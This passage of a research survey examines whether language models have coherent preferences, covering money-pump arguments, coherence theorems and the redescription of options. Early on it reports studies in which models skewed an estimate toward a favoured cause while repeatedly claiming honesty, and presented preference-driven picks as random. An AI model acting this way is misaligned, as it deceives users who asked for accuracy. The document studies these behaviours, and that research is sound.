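The agreement between stated preferences and behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes less like the original question. "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?", so a very high correlation is expected, though it matters to users who get advice that depends on the model's leanings. The two positive correlations for reading questions came with small differences in accuracy, which is possible because a rank correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. The researchers found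 no effect of preference on longer tasks, in which a model had to act over many steps.

Abstract values predict behaviour less well than preferences between named entities do. *GYROval* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models' elicited values correlated at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of matching actions, and below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values can influence their answers even when a user has asked for accuracy. In one task, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side benefited the good cause. For Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would receive the money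 if the estimate was 40 million or less. The model first arrived at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it would give an honest answer.

Another of the researchers' experiments tests whether stated preferences carry over. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, and in a separate conversation asked them to pick one of two activities at random for an undecided user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random. The bet doesn't test whether preferences carry over, because the researchers inferred the models' values from the estimates themselves.

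These results are compatible with the null result on writing. A model only has to change a number to settle the bet, or name an activity to favour it, but in the competition it had to write a better text throughout for an uncertain prize. This can't fully explain the difference, because Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

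A commenter on Zhou and Ackerman's study cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. Nahum and colleagues asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they measured revealed preferences by offering each model two tasks and having it carry out the one it chose. All five models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. The smallest coefficient was 0.016. If this is the change in log-odds per rating point, a model would have a 69% chance of choosing a task it had rated 50 points higher than the other. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, as judged by another model, at 0.33 to 0.41.

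Ackerman replied that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they would also do badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would bring. Nahum and colleagues similarly added a sentence to an otherwise unchanged task. Calling the task meaningless made every model's work worse, but promises and encouragement had mixed effects. The two studies largely agree on this point. The choice experiment shows only that stated motivation predicts which task a model picks.

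### Medical decisions and games

Researchers can also infer preferences from decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked models how probable each possibility was and what they would do, then found the weights on different errors that best explained the decisions.

Suppose a model has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. If the probability of disease is p, treating has the lower expected cost when

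p × (cost of missing the disease) > (1 − p) × (cost of needless treatment).

A model that starts treating when the probability of disease reaches 0.2 behaves as if missing the disease were four times as bad as treating needlessly, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If its stated preferences rate missing the disease as ten times as bad, it should start treating at 1/11, or about 9%. Its decisions could be consistent with one another and still conflict with those stated preferences.

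Yamin and colleagues found that many models were fairly coherent internally but were poor at reporting the preferences their decisions implied, or at adopting preferences a user gave them. In the writing competitions, by contrast, stated preferences were coherent but behaviour didn't follow them. The costs inferred from a model's decisions, however, depend on the probabilities it reports. If it reports 20% but acts on 33%, the calculation gives a cost ratio of four when the true ratio is two.

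*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preferences inferred from three multiplayer games with those from 15 standard preference tests. In the games, players had to contribute to a common good, avert a shared risk or manage a shared resource. Prompts gave the models 24 different profiles, such as a strong concern for the environment. For each setting, the researchers estimated how much weight a model put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They also accounted for mistakes and habits, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move, which could otherwise look like preferences.

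The preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Statistical models fitted to one game had some ability to predict choices in the others, so the games had something in common that the tests missed. Part of this could be a tendency to repeat moves, which would also carry over from game to game. The preferences could also be stable despite the mismatch with the tests, because the tests don't measure what a player expects her partner to do. A player who cares about others may still contribute nothing if she expects her partner to contribute nothing. The researchers had to assume how an AI system expected its partner to behave, and a wrong assumption would distort the estimated preferences.

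Transitive answers to a preference test are evidence of a ranking only in the domain tested. A researcher who wants to use a utility function to explain a model's moves in a game or its effort on a task needs to check the axioms on those kinds of decisions too.

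## Whether cycles and gaps in preference can be exploited

An agent whose preferences form a cycle has no utility function, but that is not necessarily a problem for the agent. The money pump is an argument that the agent can also lose something it values because of the cycle. It goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a story about a job offer.

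A dean has three contracts for a job applicant: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The applicant goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. While she holds A, the dean hints that for $20 she might exchange it for a contract she prefers.

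| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Her reason | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $20 | C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| 2 | C and $20 | B | higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| 3 | B and $20 | A | higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

### What the pump assumes

The applicant has to be willing to pay for each swap. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a small amount to get it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online essay, objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. A dealer could instead charge $1 with a very low probability, but there are limits to how low a probability a physical device can produce. The objection hardly matters for salaries that differ by $500, but it matters more for options that are almost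 equally good, where a noisy chooser's cycles tend to appear.

The applicant also treats each trade as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards. She would pay to swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 less. Refusing the second would leave her with C and $20 less, which she prefers. She therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps a contract she likes better than her original one. A dean who hid the later offers could still take her money, but losing money to someone with more information doesn't show that her preferences are faulty.

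### Pumps that survive foresight

In an earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a dealer who defeats this kind of planning by repeating the offers that the agent refuses. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent trusts herself to choose rationally later, even after she has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) try to remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

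In the simpler version, the dealer asks for his payment first. Applied to the job offer, the applicant holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay $20 to end the negotiation.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

She would take C at the third offer, since she prefers it to A. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. That makes her choice at the first offer one between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the negotiation, so she never has to predict how she would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000, if small changes in her wealth don't alter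 her preferences.

She could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that only the options still open to her matter at each step. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another online essay, calls this assumption very restrictive, since an agent who knows that a dealer is trying to pump her can stick to a plan.

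Gustafsson replies that at the third offer she still prefers C, so keeping A would mean choosing against her own preference. If the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers A, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. And if she wants A only because she planned to keep it, she is treating a past decision as a reason in itself, as in the sunk cost fallacy.

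These replies concern what is rational. They don't show that an agent couldn't stick to a plan, and a developer might build a machine that does. Such a machine could have cyclic preferences and still keep its money, even if decision theorists considered its behavior irrational.

### Failures of transitivity without a cycle

The simple pump works only if the agent strictly prefers every swap, so it rules out cycles but not all failures of transitivity. The coffee drinker's intransitive indifference is one failure it doesn't rule out. In a three-cup version, a drinker with a sweet tooth is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Someone using the dean's method would collect one payment from her, for replacing a one-lump cup with a three-lump cup. She would pay nothing to move from three lumps to two, or from two to one.

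A dealer could instead pay her a cent to make each of those moves. If he charged $1 for the first swap, she would end up with one lump again and be 98 cents poorer. But this assumes that a cent breaks every tie, which is itself an application of transitivity. Gustafsson therefore gives a different argument, using gambles on which of three events will occur.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
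|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G₂ | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G₃ | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

G₁ is better than G₂ in the first event and exactly as good in the other two, so she should prefer G₁. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G₂ to G₃ because of the third event, and G₃ to G₁ because of the second. Her preferences over the gambles therefore form a strict cycle, which the dealer can exploit.

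This argument assumes completeness, because it does not cover an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Money pumps therefore support transitivity in full only if they also work against gaps.

### A pump for preferential gaps

In the earlier choice between the army and the priesthood, let A be the army post at the ordinary salary, A⁺ the same post at a slightly higher salary, and B the priesthood. The chooser prefers A⁺ to A but has a preference gap between B and each of them. She starts with A⁺, and a dealer offers her B in exchange for it, then A in exchange for B. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she ends up with A, which she likes less than A⁺.

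However, she doesn't have to accept. If she settled each gap by tossing a coin, she would make both trades only a quarter of the time. She might also stop at B, which leaves the dealer with a different post and no profit. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a version meant to leave her no choice. In that version, she starts with A, and the dealer again stops once she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with |
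|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $1 |
| 2 | A minus $2 |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B minus $1 |
| She refuses all four | A |

At the fourth offer she has a gap between A and B minus $1, so she might take either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with B minus $1, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. If she is cautious, she takes B at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between A minus $2 and B, which is another gap, so again she might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with A minus $2, which is worse than A minus $1, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A minus $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept A for free.

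In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a defence of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. In the simple pump, someone who gave up A⁺ for B would then refuse to swap B for A. In the longer one, she would not take B minus $1 after refusing B, or A minus $2 after refusing A minus $1. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B. A is better than A minus $1 and B is no worse, so she has no reason to pay.

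Following this rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it forbade Y for being worse than X, and Z was worse than Y. By transitivity, X would then be better than both Y and Z, so with foresight she would have taken X.

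Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He answers that departing wouldn't be irrational either. By the fourth offer B is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to refuse B minus $1 just because it is worse than B. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that rationality requires the policy. But Thornley's rule protects an agent that follows it from the money pump even if rationality doesn't require the rule, and that protection is what matters for predicting how a machine will fare.

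### The dispute over coherence theorems

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007, and later the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. In outline, they argued that an agent can avoid throwing away things it values only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. They concluded that capable systems will avoid such losses and so will look like expected-utility maximisers. Writers on AI safety often call the supporting results "coherence theorems".

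Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to expected utility but not to losses. The Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under it, a policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities, exactly when no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The money pumps connect the axioms with losses, but they need further assumptions, and an agent following Thornley's rule violates one of them.

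In the online discussion that followed, Yudkowsky proposed a way to derive a coherence theorem. To establish transitivity, he would charge an agent a penny for each trade around a cycle. To establish completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped the money pump, since the agent would have no grounds to object. He would then add the complete class theorem to get the result. Thornley replied that the penny charges rule out only cycles and that his own rule blocks the swaps.

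Yudkowsky then said that it mattered whether the agent did worse than it could have, not whether a utility function represented it. He observed that the theorem also does not apply to a rock if one says that the rock has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but never did worse than it could have.

Another commenter suggested an agent that follows Thornley's rule and prefers one collection of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of both. It might trade three apples and one banana for one apple and three bananas, then refuse two apples and one banana because that is worse than the collection it gave up. No utility function can represent its preferences, yet it doesn't end up with less than it could have kept. This answers Yudkowsky's narrower challenge, but it does not show that such an agent could compete with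 a utility maximiser.

One critic remarked that an agent with a gap seems only slightly different from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed for a single gap but pointed out that an agent can have any number of them. One series of trades may not reveal the difference. An agent that swaps A⁺ for B and then keeps B acts as if B were its favourite, but on another occasion it might keep A⁺ and act as if A⁺ were its favourite. Observers would have to compare many occasions to detect the gap, and could easily mistake it for a mixture of rankings.

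The argument was most vulnerable in its assumption that the agent foresees its trades. A commenter imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to reach A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley's rule would forbid the last trade, but only by making the agent act against its preference for A over B. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw the trades would take A at once. He later wrote that he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its future trades. If it doesn't, this money pump gives some reason to expect its preferences to be transitive.

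### Whether AI systems would become coherent

Even if violating an axiom made losses possible, it would not follow that capable systems must satisfy it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. Company boards, for example, face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales admits that we can conclude little concrete about AI from this.

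He argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks, because a pump needs a dealer who knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. Such a dealer could often do as well by lying or by knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against either. Satisfying them also takes development effort that could have gone into other skills, and computation, since maximising expected utility over a detailed model of the world is intractable.

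Bales adds a less obvious problem, which arises when an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A trains its successor. To remove the cycle, the system has to give the successor at least one preference that it doesn't share, such as A over C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the first system considers a change for the worse. But if the system leaves the cycle in place, the successor could pay three times and end up where it began.

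Bales also points out that nobody has produced a full money pump for continuity, which leaves a gap in the case for the axioms themselves. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that a money pump for completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling AI behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point. The argument still supports a weaker prediction, that pressure on developers will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations that arise often or attract exploiters.

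Katja Grace examines the strength of that pressure in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She says an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a large enough chance of loss to make it a priority, is moved by that loss, and can change its own preferences. The pressure could be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

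Her condition that the loss must motivate the agent is the most puzzling. The applicant is $60 poorer, but she approved of every trade that led there. She could conclude that her preferences between the contracts were wrong, or equally that losing $60 is fine because she considered each of the three trades an improvement. Her preferences contradict one another and give her no basis for deciding which to give up.

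Grace nevertheless expects agents that do become more coherent to stay close to their original preferences. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a desire for a peculiar sequence of trades. This is plausible, but she offers it as a hypothesis without evidence.

Current language models have little opportunity to reform themselves in this way, so any pressure to do so would act mainly through their developers. For example, a developer could penalise inconsistent purchases during training, as Andrews proposes, without believing that anyone would ever try to money-pump the model.

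### Chat models and trading agents

A dealer cannot exploit a chat model that answers survey questions, because the model owns no goods and its answers do not trade anything. It also does not remember its earlier answers when each question starts a new conversation. The cycles that researchers find in forced choices therefore cause the model no loss, although they may harm a user who relies on its advice.

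This changes when a developer gives a model a budget and lets it trade. If the software keeps track of the model's goods but sends each offer as a separate query, the model is close to an ideal target for the 1955 pump. It sees one swap at a time, with no record of what it previously held or turned down, so it can't keep to a plan or follow Thornley's rule. Including the full history of trades in every prompt would make both defences possible, though the model would still have to use them.

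Whether a model can be exploited depends as much on randomness in its choices as on cycles in its preferences. Suppose a dealer offers to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, repeats each offer until the model accepts, and charges a fee too small to affect the model's choices. If the model accepts an offer with probability p, the dealer must make that offer 1/p times on average.

| Chooser | Chance of accepting each of the three swaps | Average offers per full circuit |
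|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Noisy cycle | 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 4.8 |
| Coin flips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 |
| Noisy ranking A, B, C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 12.2 |
| Strict ranking A, B, C | 0, 1, 1 | never completes one |

A model that chooses at random loses money almost as fast as one with cyclic preferences and noisy choices, and even a model with a single ranking loses some if its choices are noisy. Seeing a model pay for a series of trades that ends where it began is therefore not enough to show that its preferences are cyclic.

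A dealer might be able to exploit a model even if its preferences contain no cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no clear favourite, so a dealer who wrote the prompts could make the swap option A and charge for it each time. The dealer could also exploit a mismatch between the model's choices and the prices it gives. If a model values a risky gamble at $6 and a safer one at $3.50, but chooses the safer one, the dealer could sell it the risky gamble for $6, swap that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $3.50. The model would lose $2.50 even if its choices were transitive.

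No published experiment appears to have led a language-model agent through a series of trades that follows a cycle in its own preferences. The nearest work puts such agents in artificial markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten agents based on GPT-5.2 $10,000 each and access to a record of earlier rounds, so the technical means to run a money pump exist. However, the agents were told to maximise final wealth, which gives any agent that follows the instruction a ranking of outcomes and a reason to refuse circular trades.

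*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language-model agents usually traded an asset at close to its fundamental value, in a type of experiment where human traders tend to create bubbles. This suggests that they can handle prices sensibly, but trading an asset with a calculable value is little evidence of how they would trade goods that they rank by taste. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira found that models follow their trading instructions even at a loss and don't care about money unless told to. A model might therefore be indifferent to a fee, in which case paying it would not be a loss by the model's own preferences.

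A test of whether a model's cycles can be exploited would need goods that the model ranks without being told how, and a currency that it has been shown not to give away for nothing. Researchers could first find three goods among which the model's choices form a cycle, whichever option is presented first. They could then offer it swaps among those goods for a fee, and make the same offers with three goods that it ranks consistently as a control. They could run the trades with and without a record of earlier ones, and with and without advance notice of the offers, to see whether memory or foresight protects the model from exploitation.

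## What passing or failing an axiom test says about a utility function

A preference cycle rules out a single utility function, even if nobody can exploit the cycle, but only over the options as the researcher described them. Someone who still wants to attribute utilities to the chooser can deny that every answer expresses a preference, use several functions instead of one, adopt a different theory, or describe the options more finely, though each of these responses has a drawback.

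### Keeping utilities after a cycle

A researcher can't tell from a single cycle which answer is wrong, although calling one of them a mistake is the easiest way to explain the cycle. Suppose the answers are A over B, B over C and C over A. If the mistake is C over A, the true ranking is ABC. If it is A over B, the ranking is BCA, and if it is B over C, the ranking is CAB. The researcher can therefore make any of the three options the chooser's favourite by choosing which answer to call a mistake.

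A theory that puts no limits on mistakes can explain almost any behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Even a researcher who favours simple explanations can't distinguish someone who pursues her preferences imperfectly from someone who is trying to frustrate her own preferences. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to specify beforehand where mistakes should occur. The Thurstonian model does this and rules out majority cycles, so a cycle that persists over many repetitions counts against the model.

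A set of utility functions can represent the preferences of a chooser with preferential gaps. Suppose the person choosing between the army and the priesthood judges each job by its pay and how meaningful the work is.

| Post | Pay | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 5 | 2 |
| Army, higher salary | 6 | 2 |
| Priesthood | 2 | 6 |

She considers one post at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high in both columns, so she prefers the better-paid army post to the ordinary one but has a gap between the priesthood and either of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended this idea to lotteries in 2004. They showed that if preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms other than completeness, with a suitable version of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first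 at least as high an expected utility as the second.

Such a set can't represent a cycle of strict preferences, because at least one of its functions would have to assign the same option two different values. It can explain a cycle only when the choices are forced, by treating some of the answers as arbitrary. If she has to name one post, she might pick the ordinary army post over the priesthood, and the priesthood over the better-paid army post. Together with her real preference for the higher salary, these answers form a cycle. A model produces the same pattern when its win rate on a value ladder falls from above one half to below it.

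However, the theory predicts nothing about pairs on which the functions disagree. A set containing a ranking and its exact reverse implies no strict preferences, so no forced choice could contradict it. A researcher who explains a cycle this way therefore needs separate evidence of a gap in the system's preferences, such as a small-improvement test.

Some theories treat the cycle as a real preference. Peter Fishburn, who surveyed these theories in 1991, developed one that assigns a number φ(A,B) to each pair of options rather than to each option. The number is positive if the chooser prefers A to B, and φ(B,A) = −φ(A,B). To compare two lotteries, the chooser averages φ over the possible pairs of prizes, weighting each pair by its probability if the prizes are drawn independently.

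Suppose φ(A,B), φ(B,C) and φ(C,A) all equal 1, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A lottery with an equal chance of A, B or C gives a prize that ties with A, loses to it or beats it, each with probability 1/3, so the lottery's average φ against A is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. The same holds against B and C. The agent is therefore indifferent between the lottery and each option, and can choose the lottery from a menu of all four without rejecting anything they prefer to it. The theory thus makes testable predictions about risk. But for 500 certain outcomes it needs 124,750 values of φ instead of 500 utilities, and the signs of those values only record the agent's choices between pairs.

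### Describing the options more finely

An example from Amartya Sen shows why redescribing the options can be reasonable. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his host. He takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered both apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle, but it disappears if we treat "the large apple, leaving the host a smaller one" as a separate option that he ranks last.

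The same method can remove any cycle, whether or not the chooser has a reason for it.

| Question | Choice | Chosen option, redescribed | Rejected option, redescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A when B was on offer | B when A was on offer |
| B or C | B | B when C was on offer | C when B was on offer |
| C or A | C | C when A was on offer | A when C was on offer |

The three options have become six, and each appears in only one question. Giving every chosen option a utility of 1 and every rejected one 0 fits the answers perfectly. With 500 outcomes there would be 249,500 redescribed options, and some utility function over them would fit any answers to the 124,750 questions, even answers chosen by coin flip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory warns that unlimited redescription would leave expected utility theory "effectively vacuous" as a standard of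 rationality. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* criticises attempts to protect transitivity from counterexamples in this way.

Broome defended transitivity by asking for fuller descriptions of the options, but he also argued that rationality must limit those descriptions. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if it is Rome. Splitting "home" into two options gives him a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

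In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome criticizes a view inspired by David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as cyclic ones. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If any difference between two outcomes can justify a preference, Maurice can always avoid a cycle by treating one option as two, so transitivity rules out nothing. Transitivity can constrain him only if some differences don't justify a preference, so that he is rationally required to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. But that is a requirement of rationality on a single preference, which the Humean view doesn't allow.

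James Dreier replied in 1996 that whether Maurice may split the option depends on what he cares about. He may if he minds looking like a coward, but not if he just hadn't noticed the cycle. This rule is sensible for people but hard to apply to a language model, because asking the model what it cares about only produces another stated preference.

Prediction is a better test for models. The encyclopedia entry mentions proposals to choose descriptions by weighing fit to the choices against simplicity. Describing the guest as polite does well by this standard, because it adds one property, whether a choice leaves the host the smaller item, and predicts that he will also take the smaller of two pears. The description "A when B was on offer" makes no such prediction. A researcher could fit a redescribed utility function to half of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest. If every question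 had its own description, the fitted half would contain no information about the other half.

Some decision theorists accept that expected utility theory can fit any preferences. They use it to organise what an agent believes and wants, not as a test the agent could fail. On that view, a researcher can still fit utilities to a model's answers, but can't report the fit as evidence that the model is rational.

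### A sorted list that passes every test

A program could store 500 outcomes in random order and give them numbers that decrease down the list. Given two outcomes, it would print the one with the higher number. Given two lotteries, it would average each lottery's numbers, weighted by probability, and print the lottery with the higher average. For ties, it would print a fixed answer that counts as indifference. This program would satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, although it doesn't seem to want any of the outcomes and might rank an asteroid strike above a cure for cancer.

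Asking the program more questions of the same kind would not distinguish it from an agent with desires. Andrews points out that once answers pass a complete test of the axioms, no further test of the same answers can reject them as irrational. A representation theorem guarantees that the program behaves as if it maximised a utility function. Ajayi and colleagues note that philosophers often think such representations are easy to obtain, and they place more weight on whether preferences generalise to new cases.

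The theorem also doesn't show that expected utility is the quantity the chooser maximises. In 2000, Lyle Zynda made this point about degrees of belief. Anyone who can be represented as having probabilities between 0 and 1 can equally be represented with numbers from 1 to 10, if the rule for combining them with utilities changes to match. Utilities allow a similar change. If u is a utility function and v = 2^u, the probability-weighted geometric mean of v ranks gambles in the same order as the expected value of u.

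| Option | u, averaged | v, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2 | 4 |
| Kayak | 1.2 | 2.30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of a horse or nothing | 1 | 2 |

Both methods rank the kayak above the lottery, and they rank every other lottery the same way too. But the kayak is closer in utility to the horse on the first scale and closer to getting nothing on the second. Ratios of utility differences are fixed only if we assume that the chooser averages utilities, and no choice between lotteries can test that assumption.

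Utilities have no absolute level. Two people might have the same preferences over every lottery even though one thinks the best option is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. If two language models have the same fitted utilities, it doesn't follow that an outcome matters equally to both, or that it matters to either.

In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that representation theorems can't establish what utilities are or that we should maximise them. One problem is that people often violate the axioms, in which case the theorems assign them no utilities, even though they clearly want things. So passing the tests isn't necessary for having desires, and it isn't enough either.

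### What more a utility function might require

A realist thinks a chooser has a utility function only if something inside it plays the role of desire, combining with beliefs to produce action. The sorted list is an internal ranking that causes the program's answers, but it doesn't play that role, because the program has no tendency to bring about the outcomes near the top. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to find a score for each outcome in a model's activations, but that is only part of what a realist needs.

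According to interpretivists, a chooser has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. We can predict the program's answers perfectly with a utility function, but we can do so equally well by knowing that it looks up two numbers and prints the outcome with the higher one. The program does nothing else that desires might help to explain, and its random ranking makes little sense as a set of desires.

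Revealed preference theorists ask for less. They treat preferences as patterns of choice, so they can say that the program has preferences without suggesting that it wants anything. Johanna Thoma, who defended this approach for economics in 2021, accepts that we still need to know how someone understands her options to decide what she is choosing between. The program matches strings of characters, so it would find nothing if someone typed "a pony" for an outcome it had stored as "a small horse". It therefore has preferences between strings, not between states of the world. Paraphrase tests matter for the same reason, even to a researcher who makes no claim about a model's inner life.

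Language models do better than the program in some of these respects. They can compare outcomes nobody has listed for them, and in the UK AI Security Institute's study their donation advice closely followed their stated preferences. This gives an interpretivist more behaviour to explain. But in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, promising the models a preferred outcome didn't improve their work, which counts against treating the fitted utilities as desires in the realist's sense. A realist and a revealed preference theorist could accept all these results and still disagree about whether the models have utility functions.

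Wasson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for moral choices. They say a transitive ranking could come from a process "devoid of moral content", so it is not sufficient evidence that a model weighs moral values. But they also treat such a ranking as necessary evidence, arguing that choices which fit no ranking don't justify that conclusion. This goes too far, because May's students, choosing between marriage candidates, could have weighed all three criteria every time and still formed a cycle. Failing the test is evidence against a process that gives each option a single overall score, but not against every way of weighing values.

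### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

A preference cycle might not be a defect if value is intransitive, as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued. They imagine a series of pains. The first is agonising and lasts a year. Each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, and seems worse overall. The last is no worse than a sore fingernail but continues for millions of years. If each pain is worse than the one before and "worse than" is transitive, the sore fingernail must be worse than the year of agony. Many people find this incredible, and Rachels and Temkin reject transitivity instead.

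Temkin attributes the cycle to the fact that the factors relevant to a comparison depend on what we are comparing. Duration matters when two pains are about equally intense, but intensity dominates when one is much more intense than the other. Tversky's students seem to have followed a similar rule with gambles. A sceptic can therefore reply that our intuitions about pain come from a convenient shortcut, which may mislead us over a long series even if each step looks right.

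Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve gave a different reply in 2003, comparing the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. A simple formula illustrates the idea. Suppose the badness of a pain with intensity i that lasts d years is

i × d/(1 + d).

A pain of intensity 10 that lasts one year has a badness of 5. Badness is always less than intensity, so for any pain there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. But a series that starts with this pain and gets worse at every step can never reach an intensity of 5 or less, because its badness would then be below the 5 it started with. The drops in intensity must therefore get smaller and smaller, and the series never reaches the sore fingernail. So each pain can have a milder but worse successor even though the ranking is transitive.

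Temkin can respond by fixing the size of the steps, for example lowering the intensity by one each time. The formula then rules out a step, because nine years at intensity 9 have a badness of 8.1, which no length of time at intensity 8 can reach. Defenders of transitivity therefore have to deny one of a series of comparisons that all look plausible, while Rachels and Temkin have to give up transitivity. Broome thinks transitivity can't be given up, because it is part of what "better than" means.

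Temkin's view may undermine more than transitivity. If the relevant factors can change with the comparison, then unless something guarantees that they stay the same when we compare B with A instead of A with B, each might be better than the other. A language model that reverses its answer when the options change places behaves this way, but nobody concludes from this that each option really is better than the other.

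If Rachels and Temkin are right, a model that judged pains correctly would sometimes choose in a cycle, and training it to be transitive would make its judgments worse. But this would justify only cycles that follow from their argument, which appear in both presentation orders and arise where each step trades a small loss on one dimension for a large gain on another. Cycles in judgments of which of two cities has more people would still be errors, since population is a single number.

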